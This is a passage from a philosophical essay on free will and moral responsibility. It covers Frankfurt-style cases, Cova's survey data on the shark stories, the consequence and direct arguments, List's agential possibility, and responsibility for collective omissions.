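Stewart Goetz objected in 2005 that if determinism holds, it has already removed Jones's alternatives, so Black removes nothing. Fischer then weakened his starting point to the claim that determinism and Black together remove alternatives, and he now takes no stand on whether determinism alone does. In *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*, Widerker and Goetz (2013) replied that his reasoning is invalid, because "p entails q" and "p is irrelevant to r" don't imply that q is irrelevant to r. Let p be that Richard Nixon had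 to resign in 1974, q that 2 is not equal to 1, and r that 2 is greater than 1. Since q is necessarily true, p entails it. Nixon's resignation is irrelevant to r, but q is relevant to r. Fischer answered that he meant that Black is one *way of making* it the case that Jones has no alternative, whereas Nixon's resignation didn't make 2 differ from 1.

Stoody sympathises with Fischer but thinks the repaired argument still fails, and he explains why with a medical comparison. A patient takes two drugs for a disease. Together they raise body temperature, but the second wouldn't do so alone, and it does nothing to cure the disease. We don't know whether the first would raise temperature alone. We can't conclude that the rise in temperature has nothing to do with the cure, because the first drug may cure the disease by raising the patient's temperature. In the same way, determinism may excuse Jones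 by removing his alternatives, even if Black does nothing to excuse him. This seems right, and it means that a story with a determining sign won't persuade an incompatibilist who wasn't already inclined to give up the principle.

### Joe's taxes

Other defenders of Frankfurt try to build a case in which nothing determines the decision and there is still no robust alternative. In Derk Pereboom's Tax Evasion case (2001), Joe is considering claiming a deduction that he knows is illegal. He is inclined to do it, and only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Whether such a reason will occur to him is undetermined, and even if one does, he may still claim the deduction. A neuroscientist has fitted Joe with a device that would make him choose to evade taxes if it detected such a reason. None occurs to him, and he decides to cheat without the device intervening.

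The device looks for a moral reason, which Joe would need before he could decide to be honest, so it doesn't have to predict his decision. Pereboom adds that the absence of a moral reason doesn't determine in advance what Joe will do, because one could still have occurred to him at any moment up to the decision.

Widerker and others object that Joe is to blame only indirectly, as a drunk driver is. He should have thought more about the moral side of what he was doing, and if he could have, he is responsible because he had that earlier alternative. On this reading, Joe's case fits the tracing version of the principle.

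A defender of Pereboom can reply that thinking about morality wouldn't have cleared Joe of blame. Plenty of people think about it and cheat anyway, and Joe had no idea that one serious scruple would set off a machine. This is a good reply to the claim that attention was an alternative to *cheating*, but a weaker one to the claim that inattention is itself a fault, which Joe could have avoided and which explains much of our irritation with him. The answer depends on how a moral reason comes to occur to Joe. If it occurs by pure chance, he had no control over the one thing that could have saved him, and we may wonder how much to blame him. If he could have called it to mind at will, he could have done something decent and didn't. Tax Evasion is probably the most persuasive of the undetermined cases, but the original worry still applies to it.

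### Two processes in one head

In 1998, Mele and David Robb gave an example with no warning sign. Black wants Bob to steal Ann's car, so he starts a process in Bob's brain that Bob can't notice. The process is certain to make Bob decide to steal the car exactly an hour later, unless Bob decides to on his own at that very moment. Meanwhile Bob deliberates in the ordinary way, and nothing determines how his deliberation will end. When the hour is up, he decides on his own to steal the car. Black's process has been running throughout, but it doesn't cause his decision.

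Black's process needs no forecast, since it runs in any case. But Widerker and Moya both ask why the process doesn't produce the decision if it is still running at the crucial moment and is bound to produce it. Mele and Robb answer with a machine that makes coloured widgets. When a pellet strikes its receptor, the machine makes a widget of the same colour. If several pellets arrive at once, the rightmost sets the colour. So if a red pellet and a blue one land together with the red on the right, the machine makes a red widget. Nothing stops the blue pellet on its way, and it would have produced a blue widget if it had arrived alone. Bob's brain could follow a similar rule, under which his own deliberation always produces the decision when it and Black's process finish at the same moment.

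Stoody finds this coherent enough but objects that the two processes only happened to agree. If Bob's deliberation had instead been heading for a decision to leave the car alone, Mele and Robb say, he could not have made that decision, because Black's process had by then disabled every part of the brain in which it could take place. But in that case Bob's own thinking could have ended differently, without his knowing that the other decision was blocked, and this seems to matter to whether he is to blame. Robinson argued in 2012 that Fischer's reply to the flickers doesn't work against a case like this one, since Bob would have done his own deliberating right to the end.

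### Blocked pathways

The example of the man at the locked door comes from John Locke. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person the man longs to talk to, and locks the door. He wakes up and gladly stays, though he couldn't leave. This isn't a decisive counterexample to the principle, because the man could have decided to leave and tried the handle, and it is probably the decision to stay that we hold him responsible for.

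In a 2000 paper and later ones, David Hunt replaced the walls of the room with barriers inside the man's head. Black's device has blocked every neural pathway to a decision except one, which by coincidence is the one Jones takes. The device never pushes him along that pathway, but he can't even begin to take another.

Pereboom, who doubts that such cases work, illustrates them with ancient Epicurean physics, in which atoms fall straight down through the void but may swerve at any moment without a cause. One atom happens to fall without swerving. A second atom falls in exactly the same way inside a frictionless tube that fits it perfectly. The tube never influences the second atom, but that atom couldn't have swerved. Pereboom isn't sure whether its fall is undetermined, like the first atom's.

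Kane calls Jones's blocked brain "determinism pure and simple". Laura Ekstrom makes the complaint more carefully. She argues that an undetermined process can fail to produce its result even when nobody interferes. In Jones's blocked brain, each step had a probability of one and could not have failed to happen, so the steps form a deterministic chain after all.

The answer seems to depend on how we define determinism. If determinism means that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, then Kane and Ekstrom are right that Jones's decision is determined. But Stoody reports in a footnote that Pereboom distinguishes this idea from another, on which earlier events *produce* later ones in accordance with the laws. The device doesn't produce Jones's decision, just as the tube doesn't produce the atom's fall. So incompatibilists who object to determinism because it makes earlier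 events the real source of our choices have less reason to object to the blocked brain. Those who object because it leaves us only one possible future are relying on something very close to the principle in dispute.

Moya raises a separate difficulty for blocked brains. A responsible person should be able to respond to reasons. Suppose Bob had learned that the car had an anti-theft device that killed nearly everyone who tried to steal it. With all the other pathways shut, he would still have decided to steal it. That makes him look less like an ordinary thief and more like someone with a serious brain injury that happens not to show. A defender can reply that the injury is irrelevant as long as Bob decided for his own reasons. But this is the subtraction argument again, and it is less appealing when it subtracts damage to the brain he reasons with.

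Stoody combines Hunt's case with Fischer's strategy. He grants, for the sake of argument, that blocking amounts to determinism. He claims only that if Jones isn't responsible, the lack of alternatives can't be the reason, since the blocks had no effect on what Jones decided or why. Goetz's objection doesn't apply here, because the device does remove the alternatives. Stoody targets the claim that people are responsible *partly because* they could have done otherwise, which is slightly different from the principle itself. He points out that any statement of the form "P or not P" is true whenever someone is responsible, and nobody thinks it helps to make them so. Alternatives might likewise accompany responsibility without contributing to it. If they do, he says, the principle may still be true, but we have lost our main reason to believe it.

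This is probably the best way to use a Frankfurt case against an incompatibilist, but it depends entirely on the assumption that idle obstacles never affect responsibility. Some do, as the dead phones show.

### Sharks

A natural repair is to say that it matters where the obstacle is. An obstacle between a person's decision and the result can clear them of responsibility for the result, as the dead phones clear Bob, but one that only stands ready to control the decision doesn't clear them of responsibility for anything. Philip Swenson argued in 2015 that this difference doesn't matter. Cova (2017), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility*, sets out Swenson's argument and tries to answer it.

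It uses four stories. In each one John sees a child drowning and believes that he could easily save her.

- **Sharks:** John is too lazy to try, and the child drowns. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached her.
- **Penned-in Sharks:** The sharks are in a pen, but an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in.
- **Sloth:** There are no sharks. The observer monitors John's thoughts and would have given him an irresistible urge to stay put if he had seriously considered a rescue.
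- **Hero:** John saves the child without hesitation. If he had seriously considered leaving her, a neuroscientist would have given him an irresistible urge to save her.

Swenson thinks it obvious that John isn't responsible for failing to save the child in Sharks. He sees no morally relevant difference between Sharks and Penned-in Sharks, Penned-in Sharks and Sloth, or Sloth and Hero. He concludes that John isn't responsible for saving the child in Hero and, since Hero is an ordinary Frankfurt case, that we should distrust our judgement about other such cases. The obstacle moves from the sea into John's head one step at a time, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

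Cova starts with a parody. Suppose that John sets off to save the child, but a lifeguard reaches her first. John isn't responsible for saving her, because nobody is responsible for doing something they didn't do. It would be wrong to conclude that he isn't responsible when he does save her, just because his control and knowledge are the same in both stories. Cova then argues that failing to do something takes more than not doing it. If you promise to water a neighbour's plants and don't, you have failed to water them. Marcel, a French philosopher who died some years ago, didn't water them either, but it would be odd to say that he failed to. Failing requires an opportunity, and John had none in Sharks, so he didn't fail to save the child and can't be responsible for failing to save her.

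On this account, the argument fails at the step from Penned-in Sharks to Sloth, though Cova is tentative about this. In Sloth, the observer would have prevented John from deciding to save the child, but if John had decided to, he would have succeeded.

The meaning of "fail" can't be the whole answer, because the child died in Sharks whatever we call John's part in it, and we can still ask whether he is responsible for her death. So Cova adds a second condition, that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if their behaviour at least partly explains it. John's effort explains why the child survives in Hero. His laziness doesn't explain her death in Sharks, since she would have died whatever he did. In Sloth it does explain her death, because she would have lived if he had tried, and this holds even if it was inevitable that he wouldn't try. Cova compares this to the way water explains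 why there is life on Earth, even if the early universe made water inevitable.

This lets Frankfurt's defenders answer Swenson, who objected that it is arbitrary to require an alternative for omissions but not for acts. Cova replies that he requires the same thing of both, that a person's conduct must explain what they are responsible for. The difference arises because an omission usually explains an outcome only if acting would have changed it, while an act can explain an outcome that would have happened anyway.

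The weak point is the word "explains". If two bullets enter a man's heart at the same instant, and either alone would have killed him, then by Cova's test neither explains his death. Likewise, John's laziness doesn't explain the child's death, because the sharks would have stopped him anyway, and the sharks don't explain it, because John wasn't going to try. Cova sees the problem and says he is no longer confident about Sharks. Perhaps the child did die because John didn't try, and he *is* responsible for her death. Fischer and Ravizza hold this about Penned-in Sharks, though not about Sharks.

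If John were responsible in Sharks, Swenson's argument would support Frankfurt instead. But Bob would then be responsible for failing to call the police on a dead phone, which is hard to accept. It seems better to keep the natural verdict that John isn't responsible in Sharks and reject the step to Sloth. That step replaces John's inability to rescue her with an inability to want to, and only someone who already accepts the principle is likely to think that the two excuse him equally. So Swenson's argument doesn't refute Frankfurt, but it shows that he can't treat all obstacles alike just because they play no part in what the agent does.

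### What people think of these cases

Much of the debate depends on the judgement that the person in a Frankfurt case is responsible, which philosophers expect others to share. Cova reports that most people do share it, citing studies by Jason Miller and Adam Feltz (2011) and by himself (2014), and a survey of the field he wrote with Yasuko Kitano (2014). His 2017 paper adds an experiment on the shark stories.

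He recruited 295 US residents online and paid them 40 cents each. Each read one of six stories: Swenson's four, plus an ordinary rescue and an ordinary failure to rescue, both with nobody standing by. They rated eight statements on a scale from 1 (fully disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (fully agree). The average ratings for two of the statements were as follows.

| Story | John is morally responsible for the child's death or survival | John could have done otherwise |
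|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure to rescue | 5.67 | 6.54 |
| Sharks | 4.34 | 5.97 |
| Penned-in Sharks | 5.24 | 5.98 |
| Sloth | 4.75 | 4.77 |
| Hero | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Ordinary rescue | 5.53 | 5.92 |

Hero fits Frankfurt's prediction. Participants were much less inclined to say that John could have done otherwise in Hero than in the ordinary rescue, but they held him about equally responsible in both. Sharks got the lowest average responsibility rating, though many answers were near the bottom of the scale and many near the top. Swenson had thought our judgement about Sharks was firmer than our judgement about Hero, but these participants' judgements were firmer about Hero. In Sharks, they also agreed more strongly that John deserved blame for not *trying* to save the child (5.03) than for not saving her (4.32), much as we blame Bob for not picking up the phone.

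Cova was mainly interested in what predicted the ratings, so he ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with a result when the others are held constant. Agreement that John's behaviour explained the outcome was the best predictor of the responsibility ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.51. Agreement that John had actually done the thing in question came next at 0.27, and agreement that he had an alternative came last at 0.14. Together the three accounted for about 54% of the variation.

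These figures suggest that alternatives matter less to people than the principle implies, but they don't show that alternatives are unimportant. The average rating for "could have done otherwise" in Hero was 4.55, on the *agree* side of neutral. Cova accepts that many participants hadn't fully understood the stories and credited John with an ability that the neuroscientist had taken away. Their answers don't show how they would judge a man who had no alternative. The link with explanation may also run in the other direction, since someone who already blames John is likely to agree that the child drowned "because of John".

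Hero is also a story about praise, and many defenders of the principle now claim only that *blame* requires an alternative. Sloth is the Frankfurt-style story relevant to their claim, and its average responsibility rating was almost a full point lower than that of the ordinary failure to rescue. But Sloth is about an omission, and none of the six stories describes someone who willingly does harm while a standby intervener waits, as Congressman Jones does when he takes the bribe.

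## What is the ability to do otherwise, and would determinism remove it?

Many incompatibilists think determinism excuses people because it takes away their alternatives. The best-known argument that it does so is the consequence argument. Van Inwagen gave an early version in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and refined it in a 1983 book. The argument is that if determinism is true, what we do follows from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. We have no say over what happened before we were born or over the laws, so we have no say over what follows from them.

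The 1983 version needs some notation. Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, L a statement of all the laws of nature, and P any true statement, such as "Kurt steals John's lunch". N(P) means that P is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. Van Inwagen used two rules:

- **Alpha:** If P is logically necessary, then N(P).
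- **Beta:** If N(P) and N(if P then Q), then N(Q).

Few people object to Alpha, since nobody has a choice about whether triangles have three sides. Van Inwagen illustrated Beta with the sun. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in 2000, or about whether all life on earth ends that year if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life ends that year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* lays out the steps:

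1. Necessarily, if H and L are true, then P is true. (This is determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if H, then if L then P. (This rearranges step 1.)
3. N(if H, then if L then P). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. N(H). (Nobody has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L then P). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. N(P). (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

P can be anything that anyone ever did. If we add the principle of alternative possibilities, it follows that in a deterministic world nobody is responsible for anything. Tracing doesn't avoid this conclusion. We blamed Tom for his drunken punch because he could have stayed sober, but his decision to drink also followed from H and L.

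Nobody knows whether the world is deterministic, and on most interpretations of quantum mechanics it isn't. But chance events in the brain wouldn't obviously give people more control over what they do. Compatibilists think we could be responsible even if determinism is true, and they would prefer an account of responsibility that doesn't depend on what physicists discover.

The argument contains a mistake, though probably a minor one. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson described a fair coin that nobody tosses, though somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about whether it fails to land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same goes for tails. But somebody does have a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it. "If P, then if Q, then P and Q" is a logical truth, so Alpha and two uses of Beta take us from N(P) and N(Q) to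 N(P and Q), which wrongly implies that nobody has that choice.

Van Inwagen accepted this and redefined N(P) to mean that P is true and nobody could ever have done anything such that, if she did it, P *might* be false. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so the counterexample no longer works. According to *How to Make Beta Better* (2025), the repaired argument is logically valid on a suitable reading of its "if" statements. Another repair starts from the claim that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, and concludes that nobody has a choice about anything they logically guarantee. Compatibilists therefore need to object to more than Beta's wording.

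### She would have, if she had chosen to

In 1912 the British philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "she could have done otherwise" may mean only that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. Suppose no bully is involved, and Kurt would have left the lunch alone if he had chosen to. That can be true in a deterministic world, because it is a claim about what would have happened if he had chosen differently. On this reading the consequence argument fails at step 7. Steps 4 and 6 are true, because nobody would have changed the past or the laws even if they had chosen to, but step 7 is false, because Kurt would have acted differently if he had chosen to.

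Moore's account fits many ordinary excuses, such as that of the swimmer chained to the pier, who would have failed however hard he tried. The account goes wrong with people who can't make the choice. Keith Lehrer's standard example is a man with a pathological horror of blood who is offered a bowl of red sweets and can't bring himself to choose one. If he did choose one, he would take it, since there is nothing wrong with his arm. Moore's account therefore implies that he could have taken one, which seems false.

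If we add that he must also have been able to choose, we need an account of that ability, and "he would have chosen to if he had chosen to choose" doesn't provide one.

Christian List's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) adapts another of Lehrer's arguments. Suppose a man doesn't try to leave the room, and suppose that if he doesn't try, he can't leave. It follows that he can't leave, but not that he would have failed if he had tried. So "he can" and "he would if he tried" don't mean the same thing.

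The account fails in the other direction too. J. L. Austin described a golfer who tries to hole a very short putt, misses, and is furious because he could have holed it. If he could have holed it on that occasion, then being able to do something doesn't guarantee success when you try.

### Abilities as dispositions

A fragile glass packed in foam won't break if you drop it, but it is still fragile, because the foam "masks" the disposition without removing it. In the 2000s Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara used this idea to keep what was right in Moore's account. On Fara's version, a person is able to do something in certain circumstances if she has a disposition to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. A disposition can fail to show on a given occasion, so the golfer may have been able to make the putt he missed. Vihvelin counts the capacity to choose for reasons among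 the relevant dispositions, and the man with the sweets seems to lack that capacity with red sweets.

A glass that never breaks can still be fragile in a deterministic world, so on this view determinism doesn't take away anyone's abilities. A standby intervener like Black doesn't take them away either. His unused device would stop a person from doing otherwise, but the person keeps the ability, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile.

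A chained swimmer still has the disposition to swim, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile, yet we excuse him for not swimming. List gives the example of a pianist who can play a certain Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes in an audition. She has the disposition to play it well, but she can do little to play better just then. The swimmer and the pianist both have a general ability, but responsibility seems to require a specific one, the ability to act in the circumstances they are in.

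Dispositionalists can answer by specifying the circumstances more narrowly. The pianist isn't disposed to play well when she tries in front of a jury, and the swimmer isn't disposed to swim when he tries in chains. Vihvelin later similarly distinguished a person's own abilities from whether her surroundings give her the opportunity to use them. This gets the cases right, but dispositionalists then have to say which circumstances to include. If they include the whole state of the world and its history, then in a deterministic world each person does exactly one thing in those circumstances.

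### Which facts do we hold fixed?

The American philosopher David Lewis said in 1976 that he could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't, because he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system. He added that he would be no use as an interpreter in Helsinki, because he couldn't speak Finnish. These claims don't contradict each other, because he could speak Finnish given only the facts about his anatomy, but not given the further fact that he had never learned the language.

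The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in the 1970s that "can" always comes with an unstated "in view of". You can get from London to Paris by plane in view of the transport available, but perhaps not in view of your bank balance. As List recounts, Kratzer imagined a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells the judge that the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation, including all his dispositions, the man couldn't have. The philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who was asking what the man could have done in view of *some* of the facts.

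Knowles complains in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that this idea is easy to confuse with Moore's. Moore asks what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. On the view about fixed facts, doing otherwise is possible relative to certain facts, with no "if" about a different choice. Every claim about what somebody can do is relative to some facts, and the incompatibilist's is relative to all the facts about the past and the laws.

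This is a good account of the word, and it explains how the judge and the philosopher can both be speaking truly, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. The incompatibilist claims that when we decide whether someone *deserves* punishment, we should hold fixed everything that was settled before he acted, and an observation about how people use the word can't refute that.

Lewis addressed the point more directly in 1981. Suppose determinism is true, and he didn't raise his hand to vote at a department meeting. If he had raised it, then either the distant past or the laws would have been different. The consequence argument seems to credit him with an incredible power if he was able to vote. Lewis replied that this runs together two claims:

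- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the past or the laws *would have been* different.
- He was able to do something that would have *caused* the past or the laws to be different.

Of the two claims, only the one about causing is incredible, and a compatibilist doesn't need it. Compatibilists disagree about what would have been different if he had voted. On Lewis's theory, the past would have been the same until shortly before the decision, and the laws would have been slightly different, just enough to let events take another course. Others say that the laws would have been the same and the past different all the way back to the Big Bang. On either view, the past or the laws would have been slightly different if he had voted, but his vote would not have caused the difference.

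Lewis does seem to have shown that compatibilists needn't credit us with magical powers. Incompatibilists can still make the simpler claim that we are able to do only what is consistent with the past and the laws as they are. The chained swimmer would have swum if the chain had not been there, but we don't conclude that he was able to swim. Compatibilists need to explain why a different Big Bang is a more acceptable condition than a missing chain.

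The best compatibilist answer is probably that the chain would have defeated the swimmer's efforts, while the past doesn't stop a man who is trying to raise his hand. Moore saw roughly this. But the answer doesn't cover Lehrer's man with the sweets, who never even tries, and it's fair to ask whether determinism makes all of us like him.

### Possibility for agents

List thinks we can keep an outright possibility of doing otherwise in a deterministic world. Physics describes the world in full detail, while psychology describes people by their beliefs, desires and options, and their surroundings on a scale that matters to them. He calls a state described in psychological terms an *agential state*. The physical state of the world fixes the agential state, but many physical states can go with the same agential state, because moving one atom in your brain doesn't change your beliefs or desires.

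Here is a small example. Nora goes into a café, and there are exactly three ways in which the world could unfold, down to the last atom:

| Detailed history | Noon | 12.01 | 12.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1: reading the menu | a2: torn between coffee and tea | a3: ordering coffee |
| B | b1: reading the menu | b2: torn between coffee and tea | b3: ordering tea |
| C | c1: reading the menu | c2: answering her phone | c3: leaving |

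Every detailed state has just one successor, so determinism holds. If the world is in a1 at noon, for example, it will be in a2 and then a3. But histories can branch when states are identified only by their coarse descriptions, without the labels. "Reading the menu" can lead to being torn or to answering the phone, and "torn between coffee and tea" can lead to either order.

Suppose the actual history is A. List holds that something is possible for an agent at a given time if it happens in some history that matches the actual one *in agential terms* up to that time. Nora orders tea in history B, which matches A in this way until 12.01, so at 12.01 she could have ordered tea. On his view, the consequence argument shows only that another order was *physically* impossible.

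List takes the coarse level seriously because our best theories of human action describe it at that level. Decision theory gives each agent a set of options, and adding or removing an option that she doesn't take can change what the theory predicts. List argues that, just as we believe in electrons because our best physics needs them, we should believe in open options because our best theories of action need them. If psychologists found laws that fixed one choice for each agential state, he would accept that nobody could do otherwise.

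Jonathan Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that the definition makes only the agential past relevant to what an agent can do, when the two sides dispute whether the physical past is also relevant. Birch then rebuilds the consequence argument with the extra premise that nobody has a choice about how physical states fix agential ones. Nobody has a choice about the initial state of the universe or the laws either, and the three together guarantee that Nora orders coffee.

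List argued in *What's wrong with the consequence argument* that this sort of reasoning is a category mistake because it mixes the two levels of description. But we mix them all the time. In Birch's example, a person can try to keep a virus from spreading but has no way to prevent it from mutating, which is an ordinary truth about a person and an event at a physical scale.

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, object that coarse branching isn't a power Nora has. She was in a2, and a2 leads only to coffee. To order tea, she would have had to be in b2, and so in b1 at noon, and so on back to a different beginning of the universe. Someone who knew only her agential state couldn't have predicted her order, but that is a limit on the observer's knowledge. They compare this to a video game in which the screen seems to leave two moves open, but the code has already settled which will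 come next. A player who learned this would conclude that she had never had the other move.

Even something with no power over what it does can have branching possibilities. If a jukebox has a hidden playlist, the songs played so far are consistent with many different next songs, yet the jukebox has no power over what it plays. List can reply that he asks for more than branching. In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), he says that an agent with free will must act on intentions, have alternatives, and control her acts, in the sense that with a different intention she would have acted differently. Nora meets the conditions on intention and control, but the jukebox doesn't.

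Still, suppose Bob's phone had a crack, too small for any psychological theory to mention, that would have stopped his call to the police. A history without the crack might match the actual one in every agential respect, so List's definition seems to imply that Bob could have made the call. In a footnote, List mentions an amended definition that also requires that the person would succeed if he tried. This gives the right answer about the phone, but it doesn't help if the flaw is in Bob's brain and is just large enough to guarantee that he won't decide to call. In a deterministic world, the difference between a2 and b2 is of that kind.

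So List's view, like Lewis's, seems to need a reason for not holding every detail of the past fixed. He may have one, since when we blame someone we care about what she wanted, what she knew and what was in her way, not the positions of her atoms. Cyr and Gilley object that he needs to argue for this, and that his case would then depend entirely on that argument.

### Control without alternatives

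In *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, John Martin Fischer agrees with van Inwagen that there is a very potent argument that determinism rules out open alternatives. But he thinks Frankfurt's examples show that responsibility doesn't require such alternatives. His position, *semicompatibilism*, is that determinism is compatible with responsibility even if it rules out the ability to do otherwise.

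He and Mark Ravizza worked out the details in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Sally, on her driving lesson, couldn't have made the car go anywhere but right, so she lacks what they call *regulative control*, the power to do one thing or another. But she did steer it to the right, unlike a passenger, and they call this *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an act if the process that leads to the act is her own and suitably responsive to reasons.

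To test for responsiveness, we keep the process that actually led to the act and ask what it would have led to in other situations. Congressman Jones took the bribe after ordinary deliberation. His deliberation passes if, deliberating in the same way, he would have turned the bribe down had he known that the police were watching, and if he recognises reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. We leave Black's device out of the test because it played no part in what happened. Kurt's brainwashing would fail because it would have made him steal the lunch whatever reasons he had not to. Determinism doesn't affect the test, because the other situations have different pasts.

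Fischer and Ravizza require a strong ability to recognise reasons but only a weak ability to act on them. One situation in which the person would have done otherwise for a good reason is enough. They argue that a process that can react to one reason can react to any. Alfred Mele's counterexample is an agoraphobic man who can't get himself to his daughter's wedding next door but would run outside if his house caught fire. It seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding because of what he would do in a fire. But if we ask for more than one such situation, the requirement starts to look like a general ability to do otherwise, much like the general powers that Wallace thinks responsibility requires.

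Mele also raised a challenge to compatibilists of every kind. In a deterministic world, the goddess Diana creates a zygote and places it in a woman because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a certain act thirty years later. Ernie is rational and self-controlled, and does the act after careful thought. Many people feel that he isn't responsible. But Bert, who is exactly like Ernie except that no goddess planned him, seems no different in any way that matters. So if Ernie isn't responsible, no one in a deterministic world is.

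The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the comparison can run the other way. We have good ordinary grounds for holding Bert responsible, and if Diana's plans make no difference, the same grounds apply to Ernie. The argument seems about as strong as our confidence that Ernie is not responsible, and Diana's involvement may account for a good deal of that confidence.

### The direct argument

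Semicompatibilism avoids the consequence argument, but van Inwagen had another argument that doesn't involve alternatives. Beck, in *The Direct Argument Is a Prima Facie Threat to Compatibilism*, sets it out in the same form as the consequence argument. Let NR(P) mean that P is true and nobody is, or ever has been, even partly responsible for it. The counterpart of Beta is Transfer NR, the rule that if NR(P) and NR(if P then Q), then NR(Q). Nobody is even partly responsible for the laws, for the distant past, or for the fact that together they lead to Kurt's theft. So nobody, including Kurt, is even partly responsible for the theft.

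This would give incompatibilists a reason, independent of the principle, to think determinism excuses people. They lacked such a reason in the dispute over Frankfurt's examples.

Stump and Fischer discuss Ravizza's counterexample to Transfer NR. Betty sets off explosives to start an avalanche that will destroy an enemy camp. At the same moment, a goat kicks loose a boulder, which is enough on its own to bring down an avalanche on the camp. Nobody is responsible for the goat's kick, or for the fact that if the goat kicks the boulder, the camp is destroyed. Transfer NR therefore implies that nobody is responsible for the camp's destruction, but Betty plainly is, at least in part.

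Ted Warfield answered that incompatibilists need only a narrower rule: if nobody is responsible for P, and P logically guarantees Q, then nobody is responsible for Q. The goat's kick doesn't logically guarantee that the camp is destroyed. But a critic can rebuild the case by adding to the kick the laws of nature and enough detail about the mountainside to rule out anything that might stop the boulder. Nobody is responsible for any of these facts, and together they guarantee the camp's destruction, yet Betty is still to blame for it.

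A better defence limits the rule to outcomes that come about in only one way. The camp's destruction had two sufficient causes, one of which was Betty's doing. In a deterministic world, the distant past leads to Kurt's theft through Kurt's own decision, so the theft comes about in only one way.

The limit gives compatibilists a reply. In the examples that make the rule attractive, such as the sun exploding and ending all life, nobody's decision lies on the route. A compatibilist can accept every one of them and still say that things are different when the route runs through a competent person who is thinking about what to do. Fischer and others have complained that this makes it unfair to use the rule against compatibilists. Beck replies that the complaint fails and that compatibilists still have to answer the argument. *Against Logical Versions of the Direct Argument* gives a newer counterexample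 to the rule, which doesn't need a backup cause like the goat, and argues that no simple change to the rule can block it.

Beck may be right about how the debate should be conducted, but the compatibilist's point about the examples still seems good. To support the rule, we would need a case in which someone knowingly does wrong for his own reasons, and we excuse him *only* because his reasons had causes he wasn't responsible for. Ernie was meant to be such a case. Most real wrongdoers have reasons with causes like that, and we don't usually excuse them.

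## What could one person have done when the outcome depended on others?

Philosophers disagree about whether to hold the distant past fixed when they ask if Kurt could have left John's lunch alone. When an outcome depends on several people, we also have to decide whether to hold the others' actions fixed, and that decision matters even if determinism is false.

Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines an injured person under a girder that only two people together can lift. Suppose Vera and Anton are the only passers-by. Each sees the injured man and notices the other, both walk on, and he dies. There were four possibilities:

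| | Anton lifts | Anton walks on |
|---|---|---|
| **Vera lifts** | The man lives | The man dies |
| **Vera walks on** | The man dies | The man dies (what happened) |

If we hold Anton's act fixed, we stay in the right-hand column, where the man dies whether or not Vera lifts. If we hold Vera's act fixed, we stay in the bottom row, where he dies whether or not Anton lifts. Neither was pivotal, meaning that neither could have changed the outcome given what the other did. So if people are responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented, both have an excuse for the death, because the other also acted wrongly. Vera would have no such excuse if Anton had stayed to lift, even though her conduct would have been the same.

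Petersson thinks we are never entitled to treat other people's behaviour as one of the standing conditions. He appeals to Donald Regan's "co-operative utilitarianism" (1980), which tells each of us to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating, to produce the best results possible given what the non-co-operators do. But this rule takes the non-co-operators' behaviour as given. If Anton would have walked on whatever Vera did, she broke the rule by not being ready to help, but following it would not have saved the man. The rule therefore gives us a reason to say that she acted wrongly, but no reason to say that his death is her fault.

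Suppose instead that we let Anton's act vary freely. In one cell of the table, both lift and the man lives, so in this sense Vera could have saved him, and so could Anton. But Vera chooses only the row, and Anton would have to lift too. Only the two of them together had the power to save him. If we counted whatever a person could do with everyone else's help as within her own power, we would have to say that any voter could have reversed an election her side lost by a million votes.

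What we usually want to know is how Anton would have responded if Vera had stopped, taken hold of the girder and called to him. If he would have turned back, she had a way to save the man. If he would have shrugged and kept walking, she didn't. The same goes for Anton, so there are four cases:

| Who would have answered the other's call? | Could Vera have saved him? | Could Anton have saved him? |
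|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Only Anton | Yes | No |
| Only Vera | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

This makes each person's excuse depend on the other's character. Suppose Vera would have answered and Anton would not. Then she has an excuse because he is callous, and he has none because she is decent. That seems roughly right. But if both are callous, they excuse each other again, and a man has died because two people were equally bad. Neither could have offered this excuse at the time, since neither found out what the other would do. Like John, who lied about his wallet without knowing that a pickpocket had taken it, each is still to blame for not trying.

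Petersson gives a different verdict. If the two had no way to communicate, he blames nobody. If one or both refused to think about what they could do together, he holds whoever refused responsible for the consequences of not seeking co-operation. But if Anton would have ignored Vera anyway, her refusal had no such consequences.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) points out that when responsibility is based on what a person could have prevented, it also depends on the order in which people act. Suppose Anton is already straining to lift the girder when Vera arrives, and she walks past. She had a sure way to save the man. If they had to decide at the same moment, without seeing each other, she would have had no sure way to save him, even if Anton did in fact lift.

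### "Somebody else would have done it"

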